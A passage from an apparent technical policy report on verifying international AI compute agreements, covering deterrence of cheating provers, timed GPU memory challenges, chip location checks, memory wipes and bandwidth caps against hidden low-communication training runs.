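Supporters accept much of this. Because no single technique is sufficient, Ilhan and colleagues propose several layers of protection, with the strictest reserved for the chips whose compromise would do the most damage. Neutral third parties would do the checking, and manufacturers would share data in ways that protect their trade secrets. The parties could then measure how far to trust a chip, which is a more modest and realistic goal than proving it clean.

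Under FlexHEG, both parties must trust a guarantee processor and its enclosure, but these could be much simpler than the AI chip they guard. Ansari argues that treaties don't need tamper-proof devices, because tamper-evident ones combined with inspections would give the kind of assurance that the IAEA provides. Avoiding trusted hardware also has drawbacks. According to IFP's *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, cryptographic proofs still require far too much computation to be practical for AI, and without hardware security there are many cheap ways to defeat monitoring.

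The last point applies less to designs that place separate devices around the cluster, but these need well-guarded premises instead. A stronger objection to the hardware route is the time it would take. Baker and colleagues note that security features on the prover's chips would have to be present, unusually secure and used in particular ways, and most chips already in data centres fall short. Attestation could be useful now between a company and its own regulator. Between rival states, it seems reasonable to treat attestation as one layer of evidence and to make sure the other layers would still work if every attestation were false.

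### Deterring a covert adversary

None of these layers has to be perfect if the prover is afraid of getting caught. Shavit calls a prover that cheats only if it expects to escape detection a *covert adversary*, a term from Yonatan Aumann and Yehuda Lindell's *Security Against Covert Adversaries* (2007). A protocol against such an adversary has to expose cheating with at least some known probability.

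Let *p* be the probability of detection, *C* the cost to the prover of being caught, and *G* its gain from cheating. Cheating doesn't pay if

*p* × *C* > *G*

Suppose a hidden training run would be worth $10 billion to the prover, while sanctions and a rival's response would cost it $50 billion. The verifier then needs a detection probability above 20 percent to deter the run. If one record in a thousand is false, and checking a false record always exposes it, 224 random checks are enough. With 3,200 checks, the probability rises to 96 percent.

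Several weak methods can also be effective in combination. Three independent methods that each have a 10 percent chance of catching the cheat have a 27 percent chance together. A method with a 2 percent chance of catching it each month has a more than 21 percent chance over a year. The chances accumulate because the prover has to escape every method for as long as it cheats.

Since *p* can't exceed 1, no amount of checking will deter a prover whose gain, *G*, is larger than the cost of being caught, *C*. A state that expected a decisive military advantage might value the hidden run at $100 billion, and in the example it would go ahead even if detection were certain. A penalty may also lose much of its force once the cheater has its new model. And the verifier can only guess at *C* and *G*, because deterrence depends on how the prover sees them.

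### Telling faults from cheating

A failed check doesn't show what caused the failure. A hash might not match because the prover altered a record, a memory error flipped a bit, or the verifier's software mishandled an unusual case. This is the *attribution problem*. Large clusters have many real faults, and a prover could pass off cheating as one of them. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, it recorded 419 interruptions in 54 days. At the same rate, a site with 40,000 GPUs would have about 19 a day.

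Suppose faults make one honest record in 10,000 fail its check, while a cheater falsifies one record in 1,000. Over 3,200 checks, an honest prover will have at least one failure 27 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for the cheater. If the verifier initially put the chance of cheating at 5 percent, an audit with at least one failure should raise its estimate to only about 16 percent.

If the verifier instead raised an alarm only after three or more failures, fewer than one in 200 audits of an honest operator would set it off. The verifier would still catch the cheater 68 percent of the time, and an alarm would raise the estimated chance of cheating to 89 percent. These figures assume that faults occur independently, but one software bug could cause hundreds of failures in a day. The parties would therefore need to run the system for a while before the agreement begins to learn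 what its ordinary faults look like.

Plausible excuses also weaken deterrence. If a check has a 30 percent chance of exposing the cheat, but the verifier accepts half of all failures as malfunctions, the prover faces only a 15 percent chance of punishment, which is below the 20 percent needed in the earlier example. Treating every failure as a violation would be no better, because false accusations would soon cause the agreement to collapse.

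The parties therefore need to agree in advance on what happens after a failure. The verifier might first repeat the computation on different hardware, then check a larger sample from the same machines, and finally remove a device to examine it in a laboratory. Each step would require the prover to disclose more. The procedure also needs a deadline and a rule for what happens if the cause is still unknown by then, or the prover could stall until the evidence no longer mattered.

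### What the prover has to protect

The prover has as much reason to distrust the verifier's devices as the verifier has to distrust the prover's chips. A recording device could copy model weights, reveal training methods or expose customers' messages. It could also give an attacker a way into an otherwise well-protected cluster. A state or company is unlikely to accept verification that makes its data centre less secure.

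One way to limit the danger is to let only hashes leave the building during normal operation. The prover can watch the outgoing link, recompute each hash from its own copy of the data and confirm that the device sent nothing else. The verifier can examine records in an isolated room on the prover's site, and only a short result in a format agreed beforehand would leave the room. If the examination requires recomputing an AI workload, the replay machines don't have to be trusted by both sides.

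Even a device that sends only correct hashes could leak information through their timing. The prover can counter this by releasing the hashes on a fixed schedule. A slow leak can still matter, because a hidden channel of about 32 kilobytes per second could carry a one-terabyte model out of the building in a year.

A malicious device on the verifier's side could also read a secret and leak it through faults, by failing or not failing according to each bit. With 1,000 opportunities a day, leaking a terabyte would take about 22 million years, but leaking a 256-bit encryption key would take about six hours. The prover would therefore want the right to remove and inspect the verifier's equipment if it fails more often than an agreed limit.

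## Timed challenges and their deadlines

In a *timed challenge*, the verifier asks a question about a machine's memory or work and accepts only a correct answer that arrives before a deadline. The verifier times the answer on its own clock, which the prover can't alter even though it can alter its chips and rewrite its logs. For example, to check that a prover has a thousand-page book on its desk, the verifier could ask for the text of page 417 within ten seconds. That is enough time to read the page out from a book on the desk, but not to fetch the book from a library.

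A deadline is evidence only if it falls between two times:

t_honest < deadline < t_cheat

t_honest is the time a compliant machine needs to answer a challenge, and t_cheat is the time the fastest rule-breaking machine needs. The deadline must fall between the two, because honest operators fail if it is shorter than t_honest and cheaters can pass if it is longer than t_cheat. The verifier can measure t_honest on a test machine, but t_cheat has to account for every way of cheating, including ways nobody has thought of. For instance, a prover that is supposed to store some data could instead fetch it from a nearby machine that has a copy.

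### Earlier uses of the idea

Arvind Seshadri, Adrian Perrig and colleagues used a deadline in *SWATT* (2004) to check small embedded devices that had no security hardware. The verifier sends a random seed, which determines the order in which the device reads its own memory to compute a checksum. Malicious code that has replaced part of the original contents must keep a copy of that part elsewhere and redirect any read that would expose the change. The extra instructions make the checksum measurably late. This approach is called *software-based attestation*.

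In 2009, Claude Castelluccia and colleagues showed that an attacker could defeat software-based attestation by compressing the program already on the device and hiding malicious code in the freed space. Random data doesn't compress, so in 2010 Daniele Perito and Gene Tsudik proposed a *proof of secure erasure*, in which the verifier sends enough random data to fill the device's whole memory and the device proves that it holds the data. To pass, the device has to overwrite whatever it held before.

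Sending that much data is slow. *Proofs of Space* (2015), by Stefan Dziembowski, Krzysztof Pietrzak and colleagues, avoids this by having the prover generate a large file itself, using a procedure chosen so that recreating any missing part takes a lot of computation. The verifier then asks for a few random pieces. The cryptocurrency Chia uses such proofs to show that participants have set aside disk space. Perrig later worked with Andrei Ivanov and others on *SAGE* (2023), which brought software-based attestation to GPUs.

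### Proving that a chip is doing nothing

The simplest claim to test this way is that a chip is running no job. A *memory exhaustion protocol* fills the chip's memory with useless data, leaving almost no room for any other job.

The simplest challenge doesn't need to be timed. Suppose a prover has a memory of size *S*, no disk, and no outside help. The verifier sends random data that fill 99 percent of *S*, waits, and then asks for them back. Since random data don't compress, a prover that returns them correctly had only about 1 percent of its memory free during the wait.

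However, a program can sometimes use memory that is already full. It can add a number to the value in a location, let a later step read the sum, and then subtract the number. Computer scientists call memory that a program may borrow but must restore *catalytic space* because, like a chemical catalyst, it ends up unchanged. Harry Buhrman and colleagues showed in *Computing with a Full Memory* (2014) that catalytic space very probably allows some computations that the free memory alone couldn't support. It seems unlikely to help much with training a model, though nobody has shown this.

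The security claim allows for such borrowing. Let *ε* be the free share of memory, here 1 percent. The prover can run any computation that needs only *ε* × *S* of ordinary memory plus (1 − *ε*) × *S* of catalytic space. If it runs anything beyond that, apart from the work it declared, the verifier should report it with at least 99 percent probability. The verifier must never report an honest prover. For provers that declare some work, the protocol may at most double the time or memory that work needs, after a fixed start-up overhead.

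This definition is too strict for a prover that declares some work, because running a language model also computes all the intermediate values inside the model, and those count as undeclared results. It is arguably too loose about time, since a prover with 1 percent of its memory free for a month could do a great deal of small-scale work. A better definition might require that the prover rarely have much free memory, or that it regularly erase what it has stored, but nobody has settled on one. The security argument also depends on memory full of random data being no more useful to borrow than memory full of anything else, which is plausible but unproven.

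The method also has practical problems. Over a link of 0.1 gigabytes per second, sending 99 gigabytes to one chip takes 16 minutes, and getting the data back takes another 16. For a site with 40,000 such chips, the verifier would have to generate and keep about 4 million gigabytes of random data. Real machines also have disks, so a prover could copy the random data to disk, use the chip for a month, and copy the data back just before the verifier asked for it.

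### Short seeds and a slow function

With a deadline, the verifier doesn't have to send enough data to fill the prover's memory. It can send 100 random bits, called a seed, and have the prover expand them to that size. A prover could cheat by keeping only the seed and regenerating the data when asked, so the protocol makes regeneration too slow to meet the deadline.

It uses two functions, each of which turns a 100-bit seed into a string that fills 99 percent of the memory:

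- *Mask* is quick. It attaches the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on to the seed, hashes each combination with SHA-256, and joins the results.
- *Slow* hashes each block many times over, so that recomputing even a share *ε* of its output takes longer than the deadline.

The protocol then runs as follows:

1. The verifier sends a seed *s*₀. The prover computes *Slow*(*s*₀) and keeps it in memory.
2. The verifier sends a fresh seed *s*₁. The prover computes *Mask*(*s*₁) and returns the dot product of the two strings modulo 2, which is a single bit.
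3. The verifier reports the prover if the bit is wrong or takes longer than 2 × t_honest to arrive.
4. The verifier sends another fresh seed, and repeats this without a pause for as long as the check lasts.

The dot product modulo 2 is 0 if the mask selects an even number of ones from the stored string and 1 if it selects an odd number. If the stored string is 1011 and the mask is 1101, the mask selects the first, second and fourth bits, which are 1, 0 and 1. They add up to 2, so the answer is 0. A prover that has dropped a few dozen bits can only guess, because the mask will almost certainly select at least one of them. It will guess right half the time, and twenty times in a row about once in a million attempts. This test is much stricter than asking for randomly chosen parts of the string.

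The verifier also has to know the right answer, but it has no deadline. It can compute *Slow*(*s*₀) afterwards on its own machine, or ask the prover for a short proof that the dot product is correct.

In the idealised version, the verifier sends seeds as fast as its link allows, and an honest prover answers each seed in exactly the time it takes to send one, so it spends all its time answering. The deadline is twice the time it takes to send a seed. Recomputing the missing share takes more than ten times as long as sending a seed, so a cheater takes more than five times as long as the deadline allows.

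Real hardware won't match these proportions without adjustment. A link of 0.1 gigabytes per second can send a 100-bit seed in about an eighth of a microsecond, but reading the memory of an NVIDIA H100 takes about 250,000 times as long. The verifier would have to send seeds more slowly, one per answer, and tune both functions to that interval. If *Slow* must take 0.3 seconds for 1 percent of the string, the prover needs about 30 seconds to fill the memory at the start, which is acceptable.

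If the verifier sends each chip a seed every 0.03 seconds, a site with 40,000 chips returns more than 100 billion answers a day. If one honest answer in a billion were late, the verifier would see over 100 late answers daily and would have to look for patterns of lateness instead of reacting to each one.

The protocol is brittle, and its security argument is still a sketch that may contain serious errors. It may also be unnecessary for some purposes. Power meters can already show that a chip is idle, whereas this test keeps the chip busy reading its own memory at full speed. To verify a promise to run only one approved model, two governments could put the chips in a neutral place, such as Greenland, and have a technician from each country set up every server together. A theoretical version of the protocol covers arbitrary declared programs, but it would need a form of program obfuscation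 that is far too slow to use. The idle case is probably most useful as a building block. The same memory-filling step can erase whole racks, and filling the memory that a declared job leaves unused would limit the space for a second job.

### The deadline for one H100

An H100 has roughly 100 gigabytes of memory and reads it at about 3,200 gigabytes per second. If memory speed limits the response time, t_honest is about 0.03 seconds and the deadline is about 0.06 seconds. The table shows the most data that other parts of the system could send to the chip within the deadline. NVIDIA rates the H100's NVLink connections at 900 gigabytes per second in total, or 450 in each direction.

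| Where the missing data are | Speed to the chip | Data delivered in 0.06 s | Share of memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| A neighbouring GPU, over NVLink | 450 GB/s | 27 GB | 27% |
| Host memory | about 64 GB/s | 4 GB | 4% |
| Another server, over a 400-gigabit port | 50 GB/s | 3 GB | 3% |
| Disk | 10 GB/s | 0.6 GB | 0.6% |
| The verifier's link | 0.1 GB/s | 0.006 GB | 0.006% |

The deadline works well against disks, because a prover that moved more than 0.6 percent of the string to disk couldn't get it back in time. But a GPU could store 27 gigabytes of the string on neighbouring chips, use the freed memory for another job, and still answer on time. This gap is somewhat wider on current hardware. In a Vera Rubin rack, a GPU can read its 288 gigabytes in 0.015 seconds and receive about 1.5 terabytes per second over NVLink, so its neighbours could supply about 45 gigabytes, or 16 percent, before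 a deadline of 0.03 seconds.

Even these figures overstate the verifier's advantage, because the neighbour doesn't have to send the data at all. A dot product splits into parts, so a neighbour that holds half of the string can compute the parity of its own half and send back one bit, using almost no bandwidth. Neighbours can also help recompute missing data. If a single chip needs 0.3 seconds to regenerate 1 percent of the string, ten idle chips can do it in 0.03 seconds.

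The verifier therefore has to challenge all connected chips at the same moment, or disconnect them from each other. Each chip needs its own seed, since otherwise the data in one chip's memory could be used to answer for the whole group. An inspector can simply unplug network cables, but NVLink is much harder to disconnect because it is built into the rack.

The chip's host processor can help in the same way, using its own memory. It is much slower than the GPU, but the GPU's advantage is smallest on simple work such as computing a parity over a long string. Replacing the dot product with a matrix multiplication would increase that advantage. NVIDIA rates the H100's *tensor cores*, the units that multiply matrices, at nearly a thousand trillion 16-bit operations per second, about 15 times the rate of its ordinary units on 32-bit numbers. Designing a matrix version that stays limited by memory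 is an open problem.

SHA-256 is also slow. A mask for 100 gigabytes requires about 3 billion hashes, each of which takes a couple of thousand elementary operations. The H100 performs roughly 15 trillion integer operations per second, so computing the mask would take about half a second, many times longer than reading the memory. The deadline would rise to about a second. In that time a disk could deliver 10 percent of the memory's contents, and NVLink could deliver all of them several times over. A practical version needs a much faster way to generate masks.

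### Tests on real GPUs

Published measurements suggest that the timing difference between near and far memory shows up in practice. In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) investigated whether a remote party that trusted neither a GPU nor its host computer could infer what the GPU was doing. They built four kinds of timed challenge and ran them on two NVIDIA GPUs, the small T4 and the H100.

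Three of the challenges keep the chip busy and measure how quickly it works. If another job is running on the same chip, it competes with the challenge and the answers come later.

In the *proof-of-work* challenge, the GPU must find, by trial and error, an input whose hash falls below a target. The hash function, Argon2, needs a block of memory for every attempt. On the T4, Monfared and colleagues ran the puzzle alone, beside a small language model that took up 2 gigabytes, and beside a 7-billion-parameter model that took up 9 gigabytes. The larger model delayed the answers more. But the search is random, and solving times follow an exponential distribution, whose standard deviation equals its mean, so a verifier can infer very little from a single slow answer. A verifier needs around 100 answers to estimate the average time to within about 10 percent.

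The *verifiable delay function* removes most of the luck from solving times. The GPU must square a large number repeatedly, and each squaring needs the previous result, so extra processors can't shorten the chain. In a test that ran up to 256 chains at once, solving times were far more predictable and grew almost in proportion to the number of steps. The chains run on the GPU's ordinary units, so a job that runs mainly on the tensor cores may interfere with them less.

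A third challenge, matrix multiplication, covers the tensor cores, which perform most of the computation in training and inference. On the H100, the matrices had 32,768 rows and columns. Multiplying two of them takes about 70 trillion operations, but the verifier can check the result without repeating the multiplication, using a method that Rūsiņš Freivalds published in 1977. To check that *A* × *B* = *C*, the verifier picks a random list of numbers *r*, multiplies *B* by *r* and then *A* by the result, and compares this with *C* times *r*. If *r* consists of random zeros and ones, a wrong *C* passes at most half the time. Five rounds reduce that to about 3 percent and still take about 2,000 times fewer operations than the multiplication. As expected, models that made heavy use of the tensor cores slowed the answers most.

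All three challenges use power and compute continuously, and they noticeably slowed the language models running beside them.

The fourth challenge tests where data are stored, and is the closest to the memory exhaustion protocol. The verifier places a 60-gigabyte block of random data in the GPU's memory. At random moments, up to two minutes apart, it sends fresh random numbers, which the GPU must combine with the stored data in a long hash computation that reads memory in an unpredictable order. In 550 measurements on the H100, answers took over 350 milliseconds longer when the data were in host memory than in GPU memory, which made the two cases easy to tell apart. When the experimenters also loaded a 72-billion-parameter model, it didn't fit in GPU memory alongside the block, so part of the block spilled into host memory and the answers were visibly late. Between challenges, the test used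 no extra power and hardly slowed the other work.

This test takes up memory that the operator could otherwise use. A standard H100 has 80 gigabytes, so 60 gigabytes of random data leave 20 for useful work. The test would suit an operator that had promised to run only small models, but it would be a poor fit for a cluster that served large ones.

The 350-millisecond gap is weaker evidence than it appears, for several reasons. The experimenters put the data in host memory themselves and did not face an opponent trying to shorten the delay. They set no formal threshold for failing a chip and measured no error rates, leaving both to later work. They also recorded times on both the challenger's clock and the GPU, but a verifier that distrusts the machine can use only its own clock. The size of the gap is also a little odd, because moving 60 gigabytes from host memory at about 64 gigabytes per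 second should take nearly a second. The smaller gap may mean that each challenge read only part of the block, in which case a prover might pass while storing less.

The random schedule works well over long periods. Challenges arrive once a minute on average, so a prover that removed the data 10 percent of the time, without being able to predict the challenges, would have about a 0.2 percent chance of passing every challenge in an hour. Monfared and colleagues choose each waiting time uniformly between zero and two minutes and see no practical advantage in other schedules, but an exponential distribution with the same average would have a small one. With uniform waiting times, the next challenge comes within ten seconds only 8 percent of the time, so the moments just after a challenge are relatively safe for a cheater. With exponential waiting times, the figure would be 15 percent, and no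 moment would be safer than another.

The most important limitation is that the prover could pass a challenge to another GPU. To prevent this, Monfared and colleagues also propose a fingerprint based on tiny rounding differences in a GPU's arithmetic. These differences identify the GPU's model but not the individual chip, so another chip of the same model could answer instead. The researchers accept this limitation, but it would be the main problem under a compute agreement, because a large cluster consists of thousands of identical chips.

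### Response-time domains

A correct answer before the deadline shows that the hardware close enough to contribute in time had, as a whole, the required memory and processing power. This hardware is the challenge's *response-time domain*. The verifier cannot tell what happened inside the domain, so the test does not show which chip supplied the resources.

The domain can extend for thousands of kilometres. With a deadline of 0.06 seconds, a distant H100 that held the whole string would need 0.03 seconds to compute the answer, leaving 0.03 seconds for the signal to travel. In that time, light in ordinary fibre can travel about 3,000 kilometres and back, so a chip in Helsinki could in principle answer in place of one in Madrid. The verifier can rule this out only by controlling the links that leave the building, which again requires guarding the premises.

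Questions that take less time to answer allow shorter deadlines, which limit where the answer could come from. For example, the verifier could put its own device beside the chip and request a few bytes from a random place in memory, with a deadline of 20 microseconds. A disk typically needs several times that long to begin a read. A machine more than 2 kilometres away can't meet the deadline either, because the signal would take too long to travel there and back. A neighbouring GPU probably still could, since a request over NVLink adds only a microsecond or so. Starting a program on a GPU also takes several microseconds, and the time varies, so ordinary software delays are about as large as the differences the verifier wants to measure.

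A verifier also learns less about the whole memory from short questions. A chip with 1 percent of its data missing would answer 99 percent of them correctly, and the verifier would need about 460 questions for a 99 percent chance of asking about missing data. The parity question covers the whole memory but needs a long deadline, so more distant hardware could help answer it. A verifier could use both types, parity questions to show that the memory is full and short questions to show that it is nearby.

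The verifier has to fill every memory in the domain at once to find spare memory. Host memory makes up more than two-thirds of the total in a Vera Rubin rack, so if the verifier filled only the GPU memory, the operator could still use the host memory to hold data or help produce answers.

### Distance and identity

The same physics can help locate a chip, and governments and companies are closer to using it for this purpose. A trusted server at a known position, called a landmark, sends the chip a message and times the reply. If the reply takes 2 milliseconds, the chip can be at most 300 kilometres away, because the signal can't travel faster than light in a vacuum. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* gives the example of a chip that is supposed to be in Malaysia. A quick reply to a landmark server shows that the chip is no further from the server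 than the buyer's site is.

A quick reply proves that whatever replied is near, but a slow one may come from a distant chip or a busy network. The operator can also delay replies to make a chip seem farther away, but it can't make the chip seem nearer. Sending challenges from several landmarks further narrows the area where the chip could be.

Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* describes how researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) compared five kinds of location check. They wanted a check to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and timed replies met all four criteria. The researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and inspections never found more smuggled chips per dollar than timed replies. They still recommend inspections as a supplement, especially to follow up on suspicious cases.

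Location checks based on response time are accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to a CSET estimate cited in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), which relies on a report in Tech Times. Light in fibre travels 20 miles and back in about a third of a millisecond, so small network delays are enough to account for the uncertainty. This accuracy is enough to distinguish Malaysia from mainland China, as export controls require, but not to distinguish a declared data centre from a hidden one in the same city.

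Unlike the memory challenge, a location check also requires the verifier to know which chip replied, because any computer in Malaysia can answer a landmark server quickly. The chip therefore signs its reply with a secret key stored inside it, and the verifier concludes that this particular chip is nearby. If somebody with physical access extracts the key, another device in the permitted country can sign replies while the chip works elsewhere, and the verifier would be timing that device instead of the chip.

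NVIDIA's own tool uses the same approach. PC Gamer, relaying a Reuters report, describes it as software that combines the chips' confidential-computing features with the delay in reaching NVIDIA's servers. On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA said it would require cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out GPUs to use the tool. Voltgrid News reports that the tool covers more than 100,000 GPUs, but that NVIDIA has given no start date for the requirement and supports the signed reports only on its two latest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. A location check can't show who is using a chip, so it doesn't help when a customer in a restricted country rents the chip remotely.

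In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose identifying each chip by its physical differences from other chips instead of by a stored key. Their method re-identified GPUs with up to 100 percent accuracy in small tests. Using it on a large cluster would be much harder, because it would have to distinguish tens of thousands of chips of the same model and keep identifying each one correctly as it aged and its temperature changed.

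## Memory wipes and bandwidth limits between checks

A verifier that can fill a machine's memory with data it chooses can also erase what the memory held before. Doing this regularly limits what a rack can retain, and capping the bandwidth of the rack's links limits what it can share. Together, these measures could slow hidden training without anyone reading the operator's code, because training, unlike serving an existing model, has to build up a large, changing set of numbers and share it between racks.

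### How a wipe works

In a *memory wipe*, the prover first fills the memory with data that can't be compressed. The verifier then asks for the contents of random locations under a deadline. If the answers are right, the prover reloads weights from the approved list, the verifier checks their hash, and the rack resumes normal operation.

The verifier could send the data used to fill the memory over the network. Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes*, a note on the company's first tests, estimates that sending the 500 terabytes needed for a whole rack over a 400-gigabit link would take two to three hours. The company instead chose to have the machine generate the data from a short seed, using a method from *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* (2024), by Bursuc and colleagues.

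Each memory location gets a 32-byte *label*. The prover computes it by hashing the location's number together with the labels of several earlier locations, so recreating a discarded label means recreating many of the labels it depends on. Some labels are still easy to recreate, so the method keeps only those that take at least *γ* hashes. The wipe is secure if *γ* is larger than *q*, the number of hashes a cheater can compute before the deadline. The verifier needs to compute only the labels it plans to ask for and those they depend on.

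Amodo Design first tried this on a Raspberry Pi 5, a small hobby computer, and overwrote more than 1,900 megabytes of its 2 gigabytes of memory, along with an attached disk. It then took measurements on a server with NVIDIA H200s. The server's processor computed 40.9 million hashes per second, or 40,900 within a 1-millisecond deadline, so the company set *γ* at 65,536 for the host memory.

The method is slow because the prover has to compute many labels that it then discards. 130 gibibytes of memory hold 4.4 billion labels, but if the memory were treated as one block, the prover would have to compute about 2,000 times as many, which would take 61 hours. Dividing the memory into small chunks greatly reduces the time. The company estimates, by scaling up from its measurements, that one tray of a GB200 rack (four GPUs and their host processors) would take 43 minutes, excluding the disks.

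The disks take far longer to wipe. The test drive was rated at 4,000 megabytes per second, but it slowed drastically after about 12 gibibytes and took an hour and 35 minutes to fill one terabyte. At that rate, filling 15 terabytes, the amount in a single tray of NVIDIA's reference design, would take about 24 hours. Readers have mistaken this for the time to wipe a whole rack. Nobody has reported timing a wipe of a tray or a rack. An operator could wipe all 18 trays at once, so a rack might take no longer than a tray. Writing to each tray's four drives in parallel could cut the time to about six hours. In a later post, Amodo Design lists memory wipes among its current work but gives no new result.

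Some memory escapes the wipe. The company expects to get this remainder below 1 gibibyte by stripping down the operating system, but that target doesn't seem to include the spare storage inside solid-state drives, which the host computer normally can't address. A table in the note estimates how much of each device a wipe can't reach, and one reading of it puts the total at about 110 terabytes for a full rack. That figure is extrapolated from estimates and could be well off, but an operator that had modified the drives' internal software could still fit eleven copies of a trillion-parameter model in a tenth of that space. Keeping disks out of the racks would solve this problem and remove the slowest part of the wipe.

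The security margin is also small. A *γ* of 65,536 is only 1.6 times what the test processor could compute in time, so a prover with hardware twice as fast might pass without storing everything. The verifier can raise *γ*, but the wipe then takes longer.

As with other timed challenges, a neighbouring machine could supply the answers. According to *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* (2025), every software-based method up to 2019 assumed that the prover could communicate only with the verifier. Bursuc and colleagues drop that assumption by setting deadlines too short for a distant helper to meet, but a one-millisecond deadline excludes only helpers more than about 100 kilometres of fibre away. The prover therefore has to wipe all nearby memory at once, including that in network switches, or the verifier has to disconnect the rack from the network first.

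### What a bandwidth limit stops

In ordinary training, each group of chips sends out a gradient about as large as the model after every batch, whereas in inference it sends out only answers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calculates that, for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, sending gradients takes 131 gigabytes per second of bandwidth, 1.5 million times more than the roughly 85 kilobytes per second needed for text.

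Plan A, the policy in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, would exploit this gap by removing the backend network. That achieves little by itself, because a rack's frontend ports can send a terabyte in under a second. The verifier also has to cap frontend bandwidth, and one suggested cap is 10 megabytes per second per rack in each direction. A trillion-parameter update, at one byte per parameter, would then take 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours, to send. If a training step normally takes ten seconds, ordinary training would run about 10,000 times slower.

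The 10-megabyte figure comes from a chatbot's rough guess that a busy rack sends and receives a few megabytes of text per second. Other estimates are much lower. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* divides the 480 trillion tokens that Google processed in a month among its roughly 3 million H100-equivalents, and gets about 20 kilobytes per second per hundred H100-equivalents. A current rack does the work of several hundred H100s, so its average might be 100 or 200 kilobytes per second. The cap on text could therefore be much tighter. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests a cap of 125 kilobytes per second for its smaller groups of chips.

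### Training with little communication

A cheater would use a method based on DiLoCo, an algorithm published in 2023, rather than ordinary training. Each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps and then shares only the overall change, which it can also compress.

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest published run of this kind. The run trained a 72-billion-parameter model over the internet, combining updates from up to 20 sites at a time, each with at least eight B200 GPUs. A site trained for 30 steps, which took 20 minutes, then sent only the largest 1/64 of its changes to the weights and saved the rest to add to the next round. Each change it sent took 14 bits, 2 for its value and 12 for its position. That averages 0.22 bits per weight instead of 32, a 146-fold compression. Sharing the updates took 70 seconds per round, so the GPUs were computing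 about 94.5 percent of the time. The model did about as well as Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in a conventional cluster on nearly twice as much text, although better data may account for part of that.

With the same compression, an update to a trillion-parameter model is 27 gigabytes, which takes 46 minutes to send at 10 megabytes per second. If each step takes ten seconds and a rack sends an update every 30 steps, it would spend 46 minutes sending for every five minutes of computing. That is roughly a tenfold slowdown, far short of the 1,000-fold target.

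The true figure could be much higher. Every site in the Covenant run downloaded every other site's update. If each of the roughly 550 racks at a 40,000-GPU site downloaded every other rack's update at the capped speed, one round would take 17 days. A central server could combine the updates first, but if each rack changed a different 64th of the weights, the combined update would change nearly all the weights and need compressing again. Training also becomes less efficient as the number of separate copies of the model grows. The reported timing doesn't match the stated limit either. One compressed update for the 72-billion-parameter model is about 2 gigabytes, which would take 145 seconds to upload at 110 megabits per second, but the reported time is 70 seconds. Perhaps the limit applied to each GPU rather than each site.

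The slowdown could also be much smaller if the racks shared updates less often. With 500 steps between updates, a rack would compute for 83 minutes and send for 46, and it could do both at once, so the cap would hardly slow it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* makes a similar calculation for Llama 3.1 405B. Assuming the data shrink 100-fold and sharing is 100 times less frequent, it finds that 13.1 megabytes per second, barely more than the proposed cap, would be enough to avoid delays.

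Synchronising less often harms the model. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) tested links of 100 and 200 megabits per second (the proposed cap is 80). On the slower link, eight copies that synchronised every 100 steps spent 36 percent of their time computing. Synchronising every 1,000 steps raised this to 85 percent, but the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose from 18.65 to 28.17.

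*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) gives bandwidths for a 5-billion-parameter model split between two data centres. With five-second steps and updates rounded to 4 bits, the chips could spend half their time computing with 0.05 gigabits per second of bandwidth, compared with 17 for ordinary training. If the requirement grows in proportion to model size, a trillion-parameter model would need 10 gigabits per second, 125 times the cap. Discarding small changes, as the Covenant run did, would reduce the data another 18-fold, to about 7 times the cap, which is roughly consistent with the tenfold estimate.

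A training run can also be split by layers, with each rack holding a few layers and passing intermediate results to the next. For one such design, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calculates a speed of 12.5 tokens per second with a bandwidth of 125 kilobytes per second, or 1,250 tokens per second if better methods made training 100 times faster. With the same improvement and a bandwidth of 10 megabytes per second, the speed would be 100,000 tokens per second, only 26 times slower than Llama 3.1's training.

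The level of the cap seems to matter a great deal. Rahman models the cheapest hardware for a run of 10^25 operations spread over many small sites. At 100 megabits per second, the hardware costs $31 million, about three times as much as a single cluster. At 30 megabits it costs $119 million, and at 10 megabits $2.8 billion. The main efficiency factors in this estimate come from experiments on models with at most 16 billion parameters and at most 16 copies, so the exact prices are doubtful, but a steep rise somewhere between 100 and 10 megabits seems plausible. Rahman considers bandwidth caps useless against hidden sites, whose operators can buy a faster connection, but inspectors can control the cables in a declared data centre.

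### How often to wipe

Wipes make low-communication training harder because each rack has to keep its own copy of the hidden model between updates. A single update may be small, but after many rounds nearly every weight differs from the approved model. A wiped rack has only the approved weights, so it has to receive the whole difference through the capped link before it can continue. If that takes 28 hours and the verifier wipes the rack every day, the rack can never resume training.

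Let *D* be the amount of hidden data that a rack needs before it can do useful work, *B* the cap, and *T* the time between wipes. The share of time left for hidden training is

1 − *D* / (*B* × *T*)

or zero if *D* is larger than *B* × *T*. For a one-terabyte model and a cap of 10 megabytes per second, wipes every 56 hours leave the cheater half its time, and wipes every 28 hours leave it none. Only the product of *B* and *T* matters, so a cap ten times tighter allows wipes ten times less often.

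The cheater will try to make *D* smaller. It could compress the difference, or train a model made of separate specialised parts and put one on each rack.

| What the rack has to receive | At 10 MB/s | At 100 KB/s |
|---|---|---|
| Trillion-parameter model (1 TB) | 28 hours | 116 days |
| The same, compressed 100-fold (10 GB) | 17 minutes | 28 hours |
| One specialised part (3 GB) | 5 minutes | 8 hours |

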